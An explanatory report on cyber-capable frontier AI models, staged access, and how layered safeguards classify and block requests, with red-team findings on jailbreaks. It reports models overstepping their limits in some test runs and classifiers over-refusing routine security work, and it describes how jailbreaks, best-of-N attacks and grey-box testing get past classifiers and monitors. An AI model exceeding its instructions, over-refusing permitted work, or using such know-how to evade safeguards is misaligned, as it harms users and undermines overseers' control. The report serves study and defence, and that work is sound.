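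Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only flaws that already had patches, it is too low, because it leaves out the difficult cases that had not yet been patched. The backlog is a bigger problem than the time for any one patch. If maintainers produced all 75 patches in the 45 days after Glasswing's launch, patching 3,900 flaws at that pace would take more than six years. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, but it would have to rise many times over for most of the patches to arrive within months.

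Companies that repaired their own code did much better. In three weeks, Claude Security's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says most of the difference arises because companies can change their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers. So a head start helps most where the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it. Opus 4.7 was already public, so the result also suggests that defenders can do a good deal without special access.

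Developers have since tried to supply fixes along with their reports of flaws. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to help develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. International Business Times reports that the company sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. The Vanguard USA also says, citing CyberScoop, that the owners had patched everything. That is doubtful for so many kernel flaws at once, since maintainers must review each patch before accepting it.

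### How soon others catch up

OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public by late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced that only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. The two models had similar results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 by OpenAI's count. This makes it hard to argue that Glasswing's members had months of exclusive access to this level of cyber capability.

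GPT-5.5's release did not give attackers all of those skills, because the public version had safeguards. Defenders kept their head start over attackers who couldn't get past those safeguards. A competitor with weak safeguards can therefore cut short the head start that another company's staged release gives defenders, and that company can't prevent it.

Models with downloadable weights limit staged release more firmly, since whoever runs them can remove their safeguards. AISI estimated in July that these models were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Counted from 7 April, that lag would bring them to Mythos Preview's level between early August and early November. The estimate describes a general trend, so it does not show that any particular open model reached that level in that period. Anthropic's June forecast was slower, expecting many other companies to have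 models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

A four-month lag is long enough to deal with one flaw. If a maintainer needs two weeks to write a patch and users get the customary 45 days to install it, the process takes about two months from the report. The lag is too short for a maintainer with a long queue, or for equipment that its owners rarely update. Capable models also help attackers turn a published patch into an exploit faster.

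Defenders who have searched their code with one model still need early access to the next. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round with a new Claude model has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 high-severity flaws in the same browser. The successive rounds do seem to leave less for an attacker with an older model to find.

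### Small and foreign defenders

Glasswing reached about 200 organisations after its June expansion. When announcing the expansion, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The selection was defensible if Anthropic could admit only a few, because a fix in a major operating system or browser protects everyone who uses it, but the selection did little for a hospital with its own old software.

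In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026), who teaches mobile development in Paris, argues that restricted access favours companies that can afford compliance contracts, while the independent open-source projects they rely on receive the resulting bug reports. The claim that access favours these companies is less true than it was in April. Individual maintainers can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with an ordinary paid plan, and OpenAI admits approved individuals to Daybreak. Prices have also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

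In August, Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund that gives model credits to organisations that help secure open-source projects. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Credits pay for model use, but the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were short of time, so O'Shei's point about the flood of reports stands even if every maintainer gets access.

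Other defenders have access but find it too restricted. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's answer is that they should apply for Red. The complaint will grow stronger as open models improve, because attackers will be able to get more of the restricted capabilities from those models.

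Foreign defenders' access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. The June expansion included organisations in more than 15 countries, and Anthropic promised more. However, a foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must go through a review that involves the US government. The June export-control order also showed that the government can interrupt access at a few hours' or days' notice, after defenders have come to rely on the models.

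### Control by a few companies

Restricted access lets developers influence who can defend themselves well. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

Glasswing's early members keep some of their advantage. Anthropic moved existing members to Specialized Access, its least restricted tier, while new applicants for that tier face an in-depth review. Several founding partners sell security products, and in August Anthropic began helping partners build Mythos 5 into such products. Competitors without permission cannot offer their customers products that include the model.

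Anthropic has partly answered the objection by publishing criteria and opening applications, so admission no longer depends on an invitation. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large-scale work of this kind. Such a body could also take over decisions about access, which would address the concern more directly. Giving everyone the unrestricted model would remove the developers' power to choose, but it would also give criminals the same tools before most of the known flaws had patches.

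### Stolen and misused accounts

A vetted account can be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. Someone who takes over a Daybreak Red account can use a model that completed 95% of advanced requests in OpenAI's test, without having to disguise their own requests.

Both companies therefore put much of their effort into securing accounts. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that protects the account even if someone tricks the user into revealing a password. By default, programs can use GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. Anthropic limits how many people can use its two higher tiers and generally requires customers to let it retain data to look for misuse. For several other controls, such as background checks and the security of employees' devices, it relies on organisations' own declarations.

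Secure logins do not stop an approved user from attacking someone. The developer may know who the user is but not whether the target's owner agreed to a test. OpenAI made the same distinction in May, when it said that wider access would require more confidence about the targets and the authorisation as well as the user. It now checks whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches what the user is allowed to do. Retained records can help investigators afterwards, but the attack may already have succeeded.

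Even an honest user can cause harm if the model exceeds its instructions. OpenAI lists this, alongside deliberate misuse, as a risk of running models with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI tested its models without their usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times. At the newer rate, the model would still overstep in about seven of every 10,000 similar runs. OpenAI advises customers to keep models with reduced safeguards away from sensitive systems and the open internet, so that a mistake by the model is less likely to affect anyone else.

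## How do the safeguards decide what to block?

The safeguards on a public model have to tell attackers from defenders mostly by what users type. GPT-5.6, whose design OpenAI published in July 2026, has six layers of safeguards, ranging from the model's own refusals to account closures.

### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on a policy that allows security education, debugging and human-led searches for flaws. The policy forbids malware development and some high-risk dual-use work, such as chaining several flaws together to exploit other people's live systems. A request to break into a company's live server this way clearly violates the policy, so the model itself may refuse it. But the model learned to refuse from examples, and unusual wording can sometimes get round that training.

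Talking the model out of a refusal does not switch off the other layers, as an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek about Fable 5's classifiers.

In GPT-5.6, a fast topic classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. It detects the subject rather than bad intentions, so it could flag a student's question about firewalls as well as the request to break into the server. Conversations on other subjects normally need no closer check, which keeps the total computation low.

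Sol and Terra, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, also have activation classifiers, though Luna, the cheapest model in the family, does not. As a model writes, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, which represent the text so far and determine what comes next. An activation classifier looks for patterns in these numbers that suggest the model is about to produce something harmful. When it finds one, the system stops sending the answer while a separate check examines the content. The system then resumes the answer if the content is harmless and blocks it if not. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each.

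A slower reasoning monitor, a language model that OpenAI trained to apply its safety rules, decides what to block. It compares each answer flagged by the faster classifiers with a list of threats and blocks the answer if it belongs to a high-risk category. The monitor cannot catch attacks that the classifiers miss, because it receives only what they flag. If the classifiers caught 90% of attacks and the monitor recognised 90% of those, together they would catch 81%.

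Some attacks look harmless in any single exchange, so OpenAI runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. An account that reaches a set level of risk gets a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or close the account. Companies that build products on GPT-5.6 can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the company's other users.

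### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic automatically passes most blocked requests to Fable 5 on to Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI instead lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool.

Falling back to a weaker model makes a false positive less harmful, since a defender gets a weaker answer instead of none. But an attacker gets that answer too, so the fallback is only as safe as the weaker model. CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8 still has impressive dual-use skills, although Anthropic found it "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview".

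Before the launch, Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block requests outright, and the model made no progress. Nobody tried to disguise the requests in these tests, so they show only that the classifiers recognise open attempts at an attack. Red-teaming tests whether they also recognise disguised ones.

### Why Fable 5 required 30-day data retention

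A classifier that judges each request separately is vulnerable to repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Someone who sees all 300 together can easily recognise the attempt, but only if the developer has kept them. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be recognisable only from many requests viewed together.

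Until June, some business customers used Claude under agreements that Anthropic would not retain their prompts and answers. Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nothing changed for consumers, whose data it already kept. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the business data. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

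Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found these terms hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 of them, Anthropic announced an alternative, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems search it for misuse. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

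Warning the company works well against a thief who uses a stolen company login, because the company wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the company's own security team is misusing the model, since that team may receive the warnings.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for internal work with no data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still check their traffic, but Anthropic has no stored records to search for slower attacks. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if customers misuse it.

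### Classifiers trained from written rules

Fable 5's classifiers extend earlier work on what Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers, a method Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. For instance, it might allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.

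Real examples of dangerous requests are scarce, so the researchers had a language model write large numbers of prompts and answers for each category. They translated some into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to judge users' requests and another to judge the model's answers. The second classifier scores an answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. They also used harmless requests to reduce false positives. If the developer changes the rules, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for attackers to supply real ones.

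The 2025 system increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It also used separate classifiers for questions and answers, although a harmful answer can seem harmless without the question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, the system first screens all traffic with a much simpler test called a linear probe. The probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the exchange if the total is high enough. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Only flagged exchanges go to the classifiers that need more computation.

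This arrangement used about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run the exchange classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the newer system, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026, also catches harmful prompts more reliably. OpenAI's combination of quick screening and slower review saves computing in the same way.

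Fable 5 nevertheless interrupted harmless work at a rate far above 0.05%. The research classifiers guarded against a narrow range of weapons-related help, while Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and, at launch, covered most of biology and chemistry. A developer can use a more accurate classifier to block less for the same protection, but can also use it to cover more subjects or to act more cautiously.

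### Four categories of cyber use

In July, Anthropic published the rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges on a system, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
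| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, studying how malware works | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Some prohibited techniques also have defensive uses. Security teams regularly practise evading detection or moving data out of a network to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic still prohibits help with both because they are much more useful to attackers than to defenders and appear often in real attacks.

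High-risk dual use is harder to handle because a lawful penetration test may differ from a break-in only in who does it and whether the system's owner has given permission. A contract between the tester and the owner establishes that permission, but the contract is not in the prompt. A tester can mention the contract, but an intruder can make the same claim. Accepting such claims would let through anyone who made one, while ignoring them would block honest testers.

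Safeguards decide what to block partly by checking the user's account. OpenAI's monitor, for example, blocks users outside the company's trusted access programme from running large-scale automated searches for flaws and from developing chained exploits. Verified defenders can get help with some of this work.

For finding flaws in code, the boundary between low and high risk also depends on what other models can do, so it moves as they improve. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that only top experts could otherwise identify, while allowing it to find those that widely available models can also find. But a user who asks for a code check doesn't know in advance which kind the code contains. The classifier has to infer the likely difficulty from the request or assess the flaws after the model finds them.

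OpenAI's policy puts more weight on how the work is done. It permits searches for flaws led by a person and restricts long, automated searches at scale. The extent of automation is easier to observe than the difficulty of an undiscovered flaw. But defenders with large codebases also benefit from automation, so the rule restricts legitimate work too.

### The price of the safety margin

Much of Fable 5's safety margin consists of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign requests close to them, so it hinders people who do security work more than anyone else.

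At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards across all subjects interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate for people who work in security could be much higher. If 2% of all sessions were security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, those interruptions would add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate.

Security professionals complained in the first days. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, and the security veteran Matt Suiche found that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8.

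These are individual reports from early use, so they cannot establish an error rate. They suggest that the classifiers were stricter in practice than the rules Anthropic later published, which list secure coding and incident response as benign. The problem also affected questions unrelated to security. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model, though the same question soon worked normally.

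Anthropic made the safeguards still stricter at the end of June, when it added a classifier in response to a reported bypass and accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. It loosened them in September with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 still has a wide safety margin because of its greater cyber capabilities, but Anthropic found that it produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less restricted Claude Opus 5.

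Anthropic also told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, presents this as a 60% reduction in false positives, but interventions also include correct blocks. A developer could halve interventions just by letting more attacks through, so interpreting the figure also requires a measure of recall, the share of attacks that the safeguards catch.

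### What 80.6% recall means

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. The set combined borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real use, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour that had not yet appeared in real use. Experts checked the examples. The system caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases and 94.8% of the biology cases.

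The share of real attacks that succeed could be lower or higher than one in five. Many real attacks may be easier to recognise than these examples, and the model's own refusals stop some that the monitor misses. But an attacker who studies the safeguards may produce harder cases than any in the set.

The cybersecurity result also shows how little an extra check can add. The system caught 74.9% of cases when it checked prompts, 79.8% when it checked the model's answers, and 80.6% when it did both. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, together they would have missed only 0.251 × 0.202, or about 5%, and caught about 95%. Assuming that OpenAI used the same cases throughout, the prompt check missed about 96% of the cases that the answer check missed. A second check helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately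 from the classifiers, which makes shared failures less likely.

OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than its previous models' safeguards did. Recall could have risen tenfold only if the earlier safeguards caught at most a tenth of that activity. OpenAI found that Sol's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, so much of the increase probably comes from a decision to block more dual-use work. The company calls its approach conservative and accepts that it causes trouble for harmless users.

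### What happens when the threshold moves

Attacks are rare among ordinary conversations, so even an accurate classifier can block far more defenders than attackers. For example, if 100 out of one million conversations are attacks, the safeguards, with 80.6% recall, catch about 81 of them. If the safeguards also have a false-positive rate of 1%, a figure chosen only for this example, they block about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only about one in 125 blocked conversations is an attack.

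Most classifiers give each conversation a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks the conversation. The table adds a looser and a stricter threshold to the example. All the rates are invented except the 80.6%, which comes from OpenAI's difficult test set and may not apply to ordinary traffic.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
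|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 40 | About 1,000 |
| Middle | 80.6% | 1% | About 81 | About 19 | About 10,000 |
| Stricter | 95% | 5% | 95 | 5 | About 50,000 |

Moving from the looser threshold to the middle one blocks about 440 more harmless conversations for each additional attack caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the strictest blocks about 2,800 more for each. This number tends to rise because safeguards catch the most obvious attacks first, and the remaining attacks look increasingly like normal work.

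Whether 2,800 interruptions are worth one more blocked attack depends on how much harm the attack could do. They may be justified if it could shut down a hospital, but may not be if it would only have found a flaw that every scanner detects. It also depends on how much each interruption disrupts the user. Blocked users get an answer from Opus 4.8, so Anthropic can set a stricter threshold than it could if they got nothing.

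The same arithmetic explains why developers look at an account's history before closing it. If OpenAI banned every user after one flag, it would ban about 124 harmless users for each attacker at the middle threshold. If 100 of a million users are attackers, each user has three conversations, and all errors are independent, about 52 attackers would be flagged three times (100 × 0.806^3), but only about one harmless user would (999,900 × 0.01^3).

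A classifier's false positives are not independent, because a penetration tester who asks for similar help every day may trigger the same classifier every time. The tester's history can then resemble an attacker's. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work and directs people who do this work to trusted access.

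## What has red-team testing of these safeguards found?

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its constitutional classifiers, the method behind Fable 5's safeguards. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Within a week, four of the 339 participants had answers to all eight, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Davies reported similar results for other systems in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI. The team broke every system it tested, although the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Resistance improved where developers had worked to improve it. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. A model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation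 in resistance between models.

The 2026 tests are harder to compare because the testers had different access and counted different things. Black-box testers see only what a customer sees, while grey-box testers also see some of the safeguards' workings, such as which classifier blocked a request. The counting rules range from success on several examples to success on every request in a set. Davies calls a jailbreak universal if it consistently gets a user through harmful work that takes many exchanges with the model.

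### GPT-5.5

To test GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. The jailbreak also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model carries out a long task with software tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final fix because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration fault. The test showed that experts could break an earlier configuration in less than a working day, but not whether the same attack would have worked on the final one.

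### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI and outside testers attacked GPT-5.6 Sol much more heavily. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100, a common AI chip, for about 80 years.

OpenAI judged the best attack by how many tasks it let Sol solve on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, while getting past every safeguard. The tasks involve hundreds of tool calls, such as running a program or reading a file. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% under the jailbreak. After OpenAI added more protections and ran the attack again, Sol solved none.

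A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards on nearly every call can still have a success rate of only 10.0% on such long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls and a single block ends it. To finish 10.0% of the tasks instead of 83.0%, the attack has to get through about 12% of them without a block, which means passing the safeguards on about 99% of the calls, since 0.9895^200 is about 0.12. The same attack might then succeed on almost any single question. The later figure of 0% applies only to this attack, and a variation on it might have done better.

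Four private red-teaming organisations started work on 3 June and continued for more than a month. They had grey-box access, meaning that OpenAI showed them how the classifiers labelled each request and how the reasoning monitor reached its decisions, which real attackers cannot see. A jailbreak method first had to produce forbidden answers on multiple examples, which testers graded against written criteria. OpenAI then used CyberGym and ExploitBench to test whether the method still worked on longer tasks. OpenAI says it mitigated all the findings before launch.

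AISI had the same view into the safeguards and knew the exact wording of the policy. It tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to its findings. In every round up to the system card's publication in July, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in finding flaws and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve its performance on public benchmarks.

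In each new round, AISI's experts retested the whole system and found another way past its safeguards. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

These results are stronger evidence than the size of the automated search. OpenAI published them although they reflect badly on its product, and AISI had no stake in the launch. They also suggest that computing time is a poor measure of resistance. The best attack from a search that used the equivalent of 80 years on one chip solved a tenth of the tasks, whereas people who could see how the safeguards reacted needed only hours to get long tasks done. OpenAI gives no success rate for AISI's jailbreaks, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

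In a separate test of the models' own refusals, without the outer safeguards, attackers who adjusted their approach during a conversation did about as well against Sol as against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Any improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol must therefore have come mostly from the classifiers and monitors around the models.

### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic reported that its tests of Fable 5 before the launch found no universal jailbreak. At the end of June, it added a classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of tests, according to an Anthropic figure cited by the security vendor F5 (2026). Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they covered only that one technique.

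*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides independent evidence on Fable 5. Franco, who heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, measured how often automated attacks got an answer to a particular harmful request, which is a different question from whether a universal jailbreak exists. The first round covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a second round some months later covered Fable 5.1.

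The tests used 7,826 harmful requests, about 725 of them on cybersecurity. An open-weight model without safeguards served as the attacker, with access only to the target's replies. An answer counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. The table gives the results for the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models. In adaptive search, the attacker tries several prompts and develops the most promising prompts based on the replies. In persuasion, it rewords the request once without using any reply.

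| Model | Adaptive search, all subjects | Persuasion, all subjects | Both attacks, cybersecurity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 9.24% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 1.17% |

In roughly 1,450 cybersecurity attempts per model, the attacks succeeded 134 times against Opus 4.8, 17 times against Fable 5.1 and four times against Fable 5. Attempts to get help developing an exploit succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model.

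The four successes do not contradict Anthropic's report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because the attacker tailored each prompt to one request. The result for Opus 4.8 may matter more in practice, because an attacker's blocked request can fall back to that model, which is less capable but also much less resistant to attack.

Fable 5's low attack success rates are due in large part to empty responses. Across all subjects, it returned an empty response to 43.9% of the attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate against both, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's advantage is real, since a blocked answer protects people just as well as a careful one, but it depends on blocking a large share of attempts.

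Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, which fits Anthropic's decision in September to make its safeguards interrupt less often. If the two models were equally robust and the attempts were independent, a split as uneven as 17 to 4 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Franco used a different attacker model in the second round, and that model may have been stronger. Franco considers the direction of the difference defensible but its size uncertain.

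All these rates exclude any successes that the first automated check missed, because the judges saw only the answers it flagged. However, Franco did not model the output filters and monitoring of a finished product, and expects them to reduce an attacker's success.

### Astra and the smaller GPT-6 models

Two days before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for the model alone, without classifiers or monitors. The attacks therefore got unsafe help from Sol about 41% of the time and from Astra about 8.5% of the time.

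The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because OpenAI had its attacker programs write the prompts specifically to beat earlier models, so Sol and GPT-5.5 were bound to do badly. A new model with the same number of weaknesses in different places would still have scored better. This is a realistic worry, since Franco found that the three Claude models failed on largely different requests. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker program that it had not used in training.

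A second test avoids the problem of fixed prompts by using attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of the training too. For a given number of attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again did better than its predecessors, which makes it more likely that its refusals improved in general.

The whole system, with the outer safeguards on, went through several further tests before launch. OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and none of the cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Systematic variations of known attacks also failed, but searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and was still testing the protections against adapted attacks when it published the results.

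OpenAI puts one part of this automated work at 200,000 GPU hours. That figure counts only the computing used by Astra, not by the attacking programs, so it does not show that OpenAI searched less than it did for Sol.

Four private organisations also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A method had to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then screened methods by how much of the model's ability survived, first on part of ExploitBench and then on the full benchmark. This was harder to pass than the first screen for Sol, which required only forbidden answers on multiple examples. Astra's testers may also have had less access. They received feedback on blocking decisions at each stage, but OpenAI does not mention showing them the monitor's reasoning, as it had with Sol's testers. These differences in testing may therefore account for part of the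 improvement from Sol to Astra.

AISI's judgement would help to settle this, because its experts broke Sol's safeguards in every round, but the system card lists no AISI test of Astra's.

The only outside measurement with figures for both models concerns biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Astra also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%.

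In late September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the fixed cyber prompts, and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Each of these tests used its own attacks, so their results can't show which developer's safeguards are stronger. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They work for or with FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. They used public interfaces open to any paying developer. In the week of 29 June they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models that newer versions were about to replace. In the week of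 13 July they tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5.

The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known attacks. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All 1,500 were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers.

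The harmful requests covered five subjects: cybersecurity, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosives. For each subject, an attack had to pass three stages. It advanced if it worked on at least half of eight requests, and then on at least half of 24 others. The last stage used all 72 requests, and the researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%).

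| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they did find some in Grok 4.3. In biology, expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, but the successor had as many or more in every other subject. Newer versions are not always safer, as Fable 5.1's results also suggest.

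Experience made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues observed that random and expert-built attacks succeeded on nearly the same combinations of model and subject (a correlation of 0.93). The expert did better mainly by leaving out ingredients that do not work, rather than by finding different weaknesses.

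The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The search found nothing for Fable 5 and Sol, so their figures are statistical lower limits calculated from that result. These limits apply to this kind of search, not to every way of finding a jailbreak.

For Grok 4.5, the cost in cybersecurity alone was $24. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every subject. The full report does not support this, because it counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject, and the expert-built attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5.

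Automated graders decided whether each answer was harmful, relevant and detailed enough, and the researchers compared their decisions with human labels on 600 answers. In cybersecurity, the graders missed 11.4% of the real successes, which made the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak stricter in practice. If the graders miss successes evenly, an attack that works on 80% of the requests scores about 71% and does not count. To reach 75%, it would have to work on about 85%. A few universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted for this reason, but the error is much too small to explain the difference between finding hundreds of them and finding none.

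The graders also did not check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less competent, so some of the harmful answers may have been useless. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to recent research, this loss is disappearing as models improve. OpenAI's CyberGym result for Sol is consistent with this, since the best jailbreak lowered the score by less than one percentage point.

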